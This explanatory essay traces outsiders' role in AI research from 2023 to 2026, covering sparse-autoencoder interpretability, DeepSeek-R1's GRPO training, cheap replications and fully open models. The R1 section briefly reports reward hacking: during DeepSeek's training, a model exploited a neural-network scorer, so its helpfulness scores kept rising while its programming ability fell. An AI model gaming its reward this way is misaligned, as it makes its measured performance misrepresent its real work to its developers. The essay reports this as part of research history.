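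A network with room for only one number can store two features, x₁ and x₂, as h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is 0 when absent and between 0 and 1 when present. The network recovers x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

| x₁ | x₂ | Stored number h | Recovered x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
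| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

The scheme fails only when both features are present. If each appears independently in 5 per cent of inputs, they coincide in 0.25 per cent, so the network can store a second feature with very little error. If each appears in half of inputs, they coincide in a quarter, and the scheme is much less useful. Most features of text are rare, so very few tokens have anything to do with Martin Luther King, for example.

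Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find their own schemes. The network compressed a list of features x to a shorter list h = Wx, then tried to recover the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Its penalty was the squared error on each feature, with more important features counting for more. When they gave it five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features occurred:

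- With features that were nearly always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others.
- With features absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- With features absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so real models, which have thousands of dimensions, could hold an enormous number of features.

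The toy networks prove that superposition can happen, but they don't prove that it explains every confusing neuron in a large model. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry might be partly peculiar to their examples, and they had trouble defining a feature. But the experiments were tiny, and the team published a code notebook that reproduced several of the figures. Anyone who accepted the idea could now work on how to find the features of a real model when nobody knows which directions to look in.

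### The sparse autoencoder

Conjecture, an AI safety company, took up the problem within months. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the researchers made artificial activations from features they had chosen and trained a very simple network to recover those features. To their surprise, it worked. Their code was proprietary, so outsiders rewrote it. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* announced a public version for others to test and extend and mentioned that Trenton Bricken had also replicated the result at Anthropic.

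A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few features. The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, works as follows. Let x be the activations for one token at one layer. The encoder computes a strength for each of n features:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

M is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and b is a list of learned offsets. With suitable offsets, ReLU sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then adds up the features in proportion to their strengths:

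x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Here fᵢ is the i-th row of M, which is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts M and b to reduce the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when x̂ is close to x. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6), and the available features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can write x exactly as 1.2 times the first feature plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first description and 2 in the second, so the penalty makes the loss lower for the description with one feature. The autoencoder must also keep every feature at length 1. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty by making the features longer and the strengths smaller, without making the description any simpler.

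Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from ordinary text without specifying which features it should find, then work out what each feature responds to. They also have to choose n and α, and there is no obvious right choice. As Cunningham and colleagues increased α, the descriptions smoothly became simpler and less accurate, with no natural stopping point. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

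### Autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023. They were affiliated with EleutherAI, the research training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and the new nonprofit Apollo Research. One of them, Lee Sharkey, had worked on Conjecture's report. On 4 October, Anthropic published its own study of sparse autoencoders, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

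The outsiders mostly studied two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. A training run used between 5 million and 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on one GPU. They used OpenAI's method to judge thousands of features. GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

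Features from the autoencoders scored better on average than single neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last one. The scores were often modest. A feature that GPT-4 described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19.

The autoencoders also lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40.

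Anthropic's group trained its own tiny transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons, but used 8 billion activation vectors to train its autoencoders, which had between 512 and 131,072 features. Bricken and colleagues examined some of these features in far more detail than the outsiders had. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron did the same thing. When the group trained a second model from a different random start, it found a nearly identical feature (correlation 0.91).

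| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Public, with several layers | Their own, with one layer |
| Activations | 5 million to 50 million lists | 8 billion lists |
| Main test | Automatic scores for many features | Close study of a few features, plus wider checks |
| What it added | Evidence from models of ordinary design | Strong evidence about what a feature does |

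The two papers supported each other. Bricken and colleagues worried that results from a one-layer model might not carry over to deeper ones, and said that the outside work on deeper models gave them more confidence. They had trained their own model on EleutherAI's Pile, and Bricken had commented on Conjecture's earlier report. This was more an open exchange between the company and outsiders than a race, though the company had a lot more computing power.

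Anthropic's paper also described an approach that failed. The group had first tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose four features are equally common, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model gets that case right and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. An outside group that read this could avoid spending months on the same approach. Douglas said academics no longer got this kind of help from the big labs on other subjects.

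Outsiders still depended on companies for some of their tools. The cloud company CoreWeave provided EleutherAI's computers, and OpenAI gave Cunningham and colleagues credits for its API. The scoring method they used required the probabilities a model assigns to each token. OpenAI's API returned these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so they had to use the weaker model for that step.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma Scope

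In May 2024, two months after Patel's interview, Anthropic showed that the method worked on a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* described autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures. When the researchers set that feature to a high value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. Other features responded to security flaws in code, flattery and deception, though a feature that is active in text about deception doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone.

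Outsiders could browse many of the features Anthropic had found in Claude, and for a day they could chat with a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. But without the model's weights or the autoencoders, they couldn't look for features Anthropic had missed or test whether its labels were right.

That July, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. They covered every layer of Google's open-weight models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B version. Gemma 2 was less capable than Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders could now test any feature in the collection themselves. Google gave this expensive work away while keeping its long-context methods private.

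To see why few others could have made this collection, consider the storage for one layer of the smallest model. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per token in its residual stream, and each takes 2 bytes:

2,304 × 2 bytes = 4,608 bytes per token

4,608 bytes × 1 billion tokens ≈ 4.6 terabytes

Google trained each autoencoder on at least 4 billion tokens. The lists of numbers from one layer would fit on a large hard disk, but the model has 26 layers, which brings the total to about 480 terabytes before counting the larger models or the other places in each layer. By comparison, 50 million lists from the smaller Pythia model, with 512 numbers each, take about 51 gigabytes.

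Google DeepMind reported that it saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for the whole project, nearly 4,900 times the amount calculated for one layer and a billion tokens. The project used about 15 per cent as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, or more than a fifth of what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

A smaller group can avoid storing activations by computing them as needed and then discarding them. Running Gemma 2 2B over a billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 15 hours on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A university could easily afford that for one layer. But the group has to rerun the model for every new experiment, and a collection like Gemma Scope requires training hundreds of autoencoders and running many more experiments to choose their settings.

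A student can run this model and a finished autoencoder on one ordinary graphics chip and find out within minutes which features respond to a sentence. An autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 75 million weights and takes up around 300 megabytes, while the model takes up about 5 gigabytes. For people who used Gemma Scope, interpretability was therefore as cheap as Douglas had said, but it was not for the people who made it.

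*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found similarly interpretable features in networks that had never been trained, which raised doubts about whether the features found in trained networks were as meaningful as they looked.

### Shared tools

Free software made the work easier for people without engineers to help them. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda became an independent researcher and was frustrated that there was plenty of free software for training and running models but very little for examining them. Nanda then built TransformerLens, a library that lets users save, change or replace any activation in a range of open models with a few lines of code, and modelled its main features on Garcon. The documentation told newcomers that "you don't need large models or tons of compute", and that a free online notebook and a small model were enough for many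 open problems.

Nanda also wrote tutorials and lists of problems to try. By February 2023, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023), was introducing Nanda as someone producing resources to build the field. Heimersheim and Nanda later wrote a guide with the kind of practical advice that usually stays inside a lab, such as how to choose altered sentences and when a patching result is misleading.

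In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a suite of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with each size trained separately on two versions of the Pile. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for every model. Eleven come from the first 512 steps of training, when a model changes fastest, and the rest are evenly spaced over the remaining steps. Models trained on the same version of the data received it in the same order, and that order is public. Researchers can find the point at which an ability appears, check what data the model had been trained on by then, and test whether the ability appears sooner in larger models.

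Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, let people explore features without writing code. Each feature has a page showing passages that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. Visitors can also type in their own sentences and see which features activate. Google used Neuronpedia for the public demonstration of Gemma Scope when it released it. Researchers no longer each had to compute the same examples, and they could link to a feature so that others could dispute what it meant.

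The largest open models were still too big for most outsiders to run. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had a version with 405 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes, more than ten high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric addressed this by running large models on shared computers. The project was led from Northeastern University and received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation.

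Its software library, NNsight, lets a researcher write an experiment on a laptop, such as "replace this head's output with that one and return the logits". The library sends the instructions to the shared computer, which runs them inside the model and returns only the requested numbers, so nobody has to move terabytes of activations. Several researchers can use one copy of the model. Outsiders can therefore read and change activations, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, without downloading the weights. A company could in principle offer the same kind of access to a closed model, but the public project could only host models whose weights were available to it.

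### How many departments took part?

Douglas was nearly right that academic departments weren't following Anthropic, at least on sparse autoencoders. In 2023, most people doing this research outside the big companies were also outside university departments. Cunningham and colleagues were the most prominent outside group, and their paper listed nonprofits, a training programme and a small safety centre as affiliations. Their funding came from AI safety grants, including some from the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy.

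He was much less right if the question is how many academics studied the insides of language models. The BlackboxNLP workshop had met on that subject every year since 2018. In 2020, Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and Anna Rumshisky reviewed more than 150 studies of Google's model BERT in *A Primer in BERTology*, many of them about what its layers and attention heads had learned.

Activation patching was also partly an academic invention. Heimersheim and Nanda list 24 works that used some version of it:

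| Year | Works listed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 3 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 15 |

The list gives only examples, and recent papers are easier to remember. Still, a fivefold rise in one year fits Bricken's impression that the situation was changing. Researchers at Stanford, Northeastern, Berkeley, Brown, ETH Zurich and Tel Aviv University led several of the studies. In July 2024, four months after the interview, ICML, one of the main AI conferences, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside a model.

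These figures suggest that many academics already worked on interpretability in early 2024 but few had taken up Anthropic's programme of breaking activations down into features, though none of the figures counts departments. That programme was only about 18 months old, counting from the toy models, and its first convincing results on language models had come out the previous autumn. A doctoral student who read them in October 2023 and started work at once would probably have had nothing to publish when Douglas spoke.

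## DeepSeek-R1 and the return of published training methods, 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits the model's skill at mathematics and programming to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm", but OpenAI did not explain how the algorithm worked. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train models on o1's reasoning.

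Outsiders had to guess how o1 was trained. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists attempts to copy it that used tree search, in which a program explores many possible next steps, or several models working together. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on many tests, and published a method that used neither. In the first version of its report, DeepSeek said it had tried tree search and couldn't make it work at scale. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether o1 and R1 learned in the same way. But people who had spent the autumn on tree search were in the position Douglas had described in March, with no way to tell which ideas would work in a large model.

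### Learning from answers a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning directly, without first showing the model any examples of good reasoning. Training repeated four steps:

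1. Give the model a question with a known answer and ask it to write its reasoning first, then its answer.
2. Have it make 16 separate attempts.
3. Let a program score each attempt by comparing the final answer with the correct one, or by running the model's code on test cases. The program also rewards the right layout.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

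DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of training. In each round the model made 512 attempts across 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back over its own work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

DeepSeek used simple programs to score answers because a model in training learns to exploit the mistakes of a neural network that scores them. DeepSeek saw this happen when it used a network to score helpfulness, and the scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. For tasks such as writing, however, there is often no alternative to a neural network.

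R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 examples of correct reasoning, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, fine-tuned on the whole set and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2 for o1, and 71.5 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7 for o1.

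DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama open-weight families, a method known as distillation. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 47 per cent on AIME when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, while the distilled version reached 72.6 per cent. Few universities could have afforded to make this comparison, but they could see from DeepSeek's results that distillation was the approach to try first on a small model.

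### The GRPO rule

DeepSeek's rule for step 4 is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The company had introduced it in 2024. The standard method before it, PPO, usually trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO does without this network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

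Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

√((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) ≈ 0.433

The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answer more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, even those in sensible steps. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from that question, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

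GRPO also limits how far a single batch of attempts can change the model. If ρ is the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the model gains nothing more from a good answer once it has made that answer a fifth more likely. A further penalty discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

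### What R1 cost

DeepSeek gave the cost of R1 in an expanded version of the report, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each of its H800 chips.

| Part of the work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
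| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This leaves out the base model, V3. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at the same price. News reports, such as The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, said R1 had cost "less than $6 million", which is close to the sum of the two costs.

Neither figure includes salaries or the price of buying the chips. The V3 figure also excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and the R1 figure excludes the tests that DeepSeek first ran on a model with about 30 billion weights. The development costs that Strubell and colleagues found in 2019 suggest that these omissions could be large. DeepSeek's figures are a fair guide to the cost of repeating the work from its instructions, which is roughly what an outsider wants to know, but not to the cost of discovering the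 method.

### Cheap replications

Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley had reproduced the central effect on a toy problem. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check any solution instantly. The group started from Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, guessed and stopped, but models with 1.5 billion or more learned to search for a solution, check it and revise it. The published settings for the 3-billion-weight model use two GPUs, and the group put the cost at under $30.

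The Independent's headline overstated the result, since TinyZero had learned only one puzzle. Jiayi Pan, the doctoral student who led the work, gives the same caveat in Mindplex's *TinyZero emulates DeepSeek for $30 on a specific task*. Still, a student could now watch a model learn to check its own work, then change one thing and rerun the experiment the next day.

Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, used no reinforcement learning. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. From these they picked 1,000 that were well presented, difficult and varied. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent. It reached 56.7 per cent when they made the model reason for longer by preventing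 it from ending its reasoning and adding the word "Wait".

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so thinking longer helped the model solve two more problems. The rise from 8 problems to 17 is less likely to be luck, and scores on two larger tests also improved by 9 and 11 points. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results than training on the chosen 1,000, while using all 59,000 gave only slightly better ones. Only 53.6 per cent of the chosen solutions were correct, which suggests that the model was mainly learning a way of working that it was already nearly capable of.

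But s1 depended on another company's reasoning model, Gemini. Google let users see Gemini's reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's to prevent this kind of copying. R1's open licence made the dependence less awkward. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the group's next version, s1.1, which used R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's.

The most ambitious replication was *Open R1* (2025) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The project planned to rebuild in three steps what DeepSeek had withheld: reproduce the distilled models, reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and then go through all the stages from base model to finished model. Hugging Face announced in May 2025 that it had completed the first step, and the project's page does not mark the other two as complete. Its distilled model with 7 billion weights scored 52.7 per cent on AIME, compared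 with 51.3 per cent for DeepSeek's equivalent, but scored lower on MATH-500, with 89.0 per cent compared with 93.5 per cent.

| Project | Starting model | Data | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | Countdown puzzles | 2 GPUs, under $30 | Learned to search and check, in one game |
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | AIME from 26.7 to 56.7 per cent |
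| Open R1, first step | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 350,000 pieces of R1's reasoning | Recipe written for 8 H100s | Matched DeepSeek's distilled model on most tests |

The hardware column covers only the final training. To make an earlier dataset of 220,000 problems, Hugging Face ran R1 on 512 H100s, which produced 180,000 reasoning traces a day. At $2 an hour per GPU, this cost about $25,000 a day. Hugging Face released the dataset for free, as Google had done with Gemma Scope.

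### Corrections from universities

DeepSeek had published its training rule as well as the model, so other people could check the rule for mistakes. In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues found two, which they described in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They worked at Sea AI Lab, a company laboratory in Singapore, and at two of the city's universities.

The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's advantage equally among its tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for the short answer and 0.00058 for the long one. Training therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token, and the model drifts towards producing them. Liu and colleagues argued that this bias could partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer, which many readers had seen as a sign of deepening thought.

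Dividing by the standard deviation also gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. When one of 16 attempts is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division multiplies every difference from the mean by about 4. When half the attempts are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles the differences.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In the example with four answers, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25. Wrong answers stopped growing longer, and accuracy did not fall. Their model with 7 billion weights reached 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight A100 chips, which many departments could afford. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same length bias, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO to anyone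 whose model writes longer answers without becoming more accurate. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) stopped dividing by the standard deviation when it trained Olmo 3.

They also ran V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and proposed checking its work. In R1-Zero, answers with more of this self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek's training had clearly improved the model, but by strengthening behaviors it already had. Outsiders could establish this only because DeepSeek had released the weights of both models.

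### Rewards at random

Almost everybody was using Qwen models, and Liu and colleagues found that one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did better without a template, the standard text developers usually put around a question to mark it as one to answer. The model averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics tests when given the bare question, 26.5 with the template from its maker, Alibaba, and zero with R1's. The researchers suspected that Alibaba had included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text. If so, reinforcement learning could raise the score just by teaching the model to cope with the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argued that the gains in several papers on reinforcement learning looked large because the starting scores were too low.

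Shao, Li and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) how badly a result on one model could mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only the reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
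| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each attempt had a 50 per cent chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced nearly three quarters of the gain that rewards for correct answers did. The same rewards mostly failed to improve Meta's Llama models and Ai2's OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. OLMo 2 improved significantly only when the rewards were correct.

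Shao and colleagues looked for a behaviour that training might be strengthening and found that Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing Python code, though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without it. Code appeared in 65 per cent of answers before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards. This increase probably explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a complete switch to code would have raised the score from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent, about half the gain.

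In a revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues explained how random rewards can strengthen a habit at all. The cause they identify is GRPO's clip. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has limits at 0.72 and 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so nothing restrains an increase, while the lower limit does restrain a decrease. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits at 0.016 and 0.024 and can reach either. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so tokens that were already likely tend to gain. (DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which would have removed most of this effect.)

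Others suspect that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment and finds the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8 per cent. On a test of new problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Shao and colleagues' results also support this suspicion. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but no incorrect or weakened reward added more than 4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model.

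*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the question as unsettled. It mentions a third view, that strong models of any family can gain from random rewards and that the effect of clipping is too small to explain this. The studies are hard to compare because they used different prompts, settings and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that its training questions did not overlap with Qwen's, because none came from the sources Alibaba had listed. But a list of sources is weak evidence, and nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's training text.

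Many 2025 papers on reasoning tested their methods only on Alibaba's Qwen models, which had become the default because their weights were free and they did well at mathematics. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that trained a model on its own majority answers and one that used a single example. Both worked on Qwen but, with a few exceptions, failed on other model families. A researcher who tests a method only on Qwen therefore can't tell whether it teaches a model to reason or brings out something already learned in pretraining. It helps to test on several families, use questions written after the model was released, and include at least one model whose training data is public.

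### What open-weight releases leave out

R1 and its best-known successors from other companies were open-weight models. Each came with a report, and some reports gave useful detail about attention or how to train agents, but the companies did not release their training data.

| Release | What outsiders received | What the company left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Weights of the base, R1-Zero, R1 and distilled models; an account of the method | Pretraining text, the 800,000 fine-tuning examples, the questions for reinforcement learning, the full training code |
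| Alibaba's Qwen3, April 2025 | Weights in many sizes; a technical report | About 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the fine-tuning data, the full training code |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | Weights before and after fine-tuning; a technical report | 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the data for training it as an agent |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Weights of two finished reasoning models; a short report | The base models, the training data and their exact size, the details of reinforcement learning |

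The gpt-oss models were the first language models whose weights OpenAI had released since GPT-2. Unlike o1, they show their reasoning in full. But OpenAI did not release the base models, so nobody can repeat the before-and-after comparison that Liu and colleagues made on DeepSeek's models.

Fortune (2025) noted soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had outlined its recipe but had not released the full recipe or the datasets. In a thread titled *DeepSeek-R1* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a contributor argued that R1 therefore did not meet the organisation's definition of open-source AI, which requires the code that filtered the data and trained the model. For a researcher, the label matters less than the checks that the missing code and data prevent. DeepSeek reported that it had removed about six million texts from its mathematical pretraining data because they shared a run of ten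 words or so with a test, but it admitted that this would miss paraphrases, which outsiders have no way to look for.

DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3-Base's training data contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Only DeepSeek can directly study how much of R1's ability came from that text.

### Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus

Ai2 published Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the data for every stage of training. The stages are, in order, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate downloads for the base model, the two intermediate stages and the finished model, for both the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the larger Olmo 3.1, which followed in December 2025.

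| Stage | What Ai2 released | What a researcher can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, code and checkpoints | When an ability appeared, and what the model had read by then |
| Selected mathematics, code and other text | Text and checkpoints | Whether the model had already seen a test question |
| Longer inputs | Long documents and checkpoints | Whether the model lost other skills as it learned to handle them |
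| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers and the resulting model | Whether a habit came from the examples |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers and the resulting model | Whether the preferred answers share an unintended trait, such as length |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions, scoring code and the finished model | Which behaviours grew because they earned rewards |

The dispute about random rewards shows why this is useful. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of the earlier OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from only 5 billion tokens later, when training on selected text had begun. Both received the same written answers and the same random rewards, but the results differed, so the answers that happened to earn rewards can't explain the difference. Something in the model changed during about 0.1 per cent of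 its training text, and because Ai2 published that text, other researchers can try to find out what, which they couldn't do for Qwen. Ai2 also released the training logs with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on OLMo 2.

Members of Marin, a project led from Stanford, describe each experiment in a public forum before they run it, and leave the record there even if the experiment fails. This gives outsiders some of the evidence at scale that Douglas thought they had lost, for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

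Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the public AI model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model* reports that it comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with 40 per cent of the data not in English. The forum post *Apertus* lists documentation, source code and intermediate checkpoints among the released materials. In Berkman Klein Center's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that Apertus is a model for AI run in the public interest. An international group that is raising $2.5 billion for public AI chose Apertus for its first product, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

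Fully open models performed worse than less open ones, but by late 2025 the gap was fairly small among models of similar size. In Ai2's tests, reported in *Olmo 3*, its 32-billion-weight base model did better overall than Marin's model of the same size and the 70-billion-weight Apertus. It came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and code. The 7-billion-weight version still trailed Qwen in both subjects, though these are also where Qwen's scores are hardest to interpret.

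## Long context, multimodality and agents: what became public, 2023 to 2026

Bricken guessed that successful methods were going unpublished after Patel asked about multimodality, long context and agents. Developers of open-weight models have since published a lot about all three, but its usefulness to outsiders depends on which parts they published. To repeat such work, a group needs the method, the training data, and the engineering that keeps the method running on thousands of chips. It also needs evidence that the method works at scale, or it may spend its money on one that works only in small models.

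### Gemini 1.5

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, the month before the interview. In its technical report, Google wrote that the model found more than 99 per cent of the facts hidden in inputs of up to 10 million tokens. The obscure language Douglas mentioned was Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers. Douglas told Patel that the model had learned it better than a human expert could in a couple of months. In writing, Google claimed only that the model translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

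Google disclosed in its Gemini 1.5 report that the model was a transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. It also said it had improved the architecture, data, training and computer systems. It withheld the model's size, the proportions of its training data and the changes that let the model take in a million tokens. Outsiders could test the results through the API but couldn't learn from the report how to reproduce them.

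### What a long input costs

Douglas gave outsiders one hint when he expressed frustration that researchers worried so much about attention's compute growing quadratically with input length. He was frustrated because the rest of the network uses more compute unless the input is very long.

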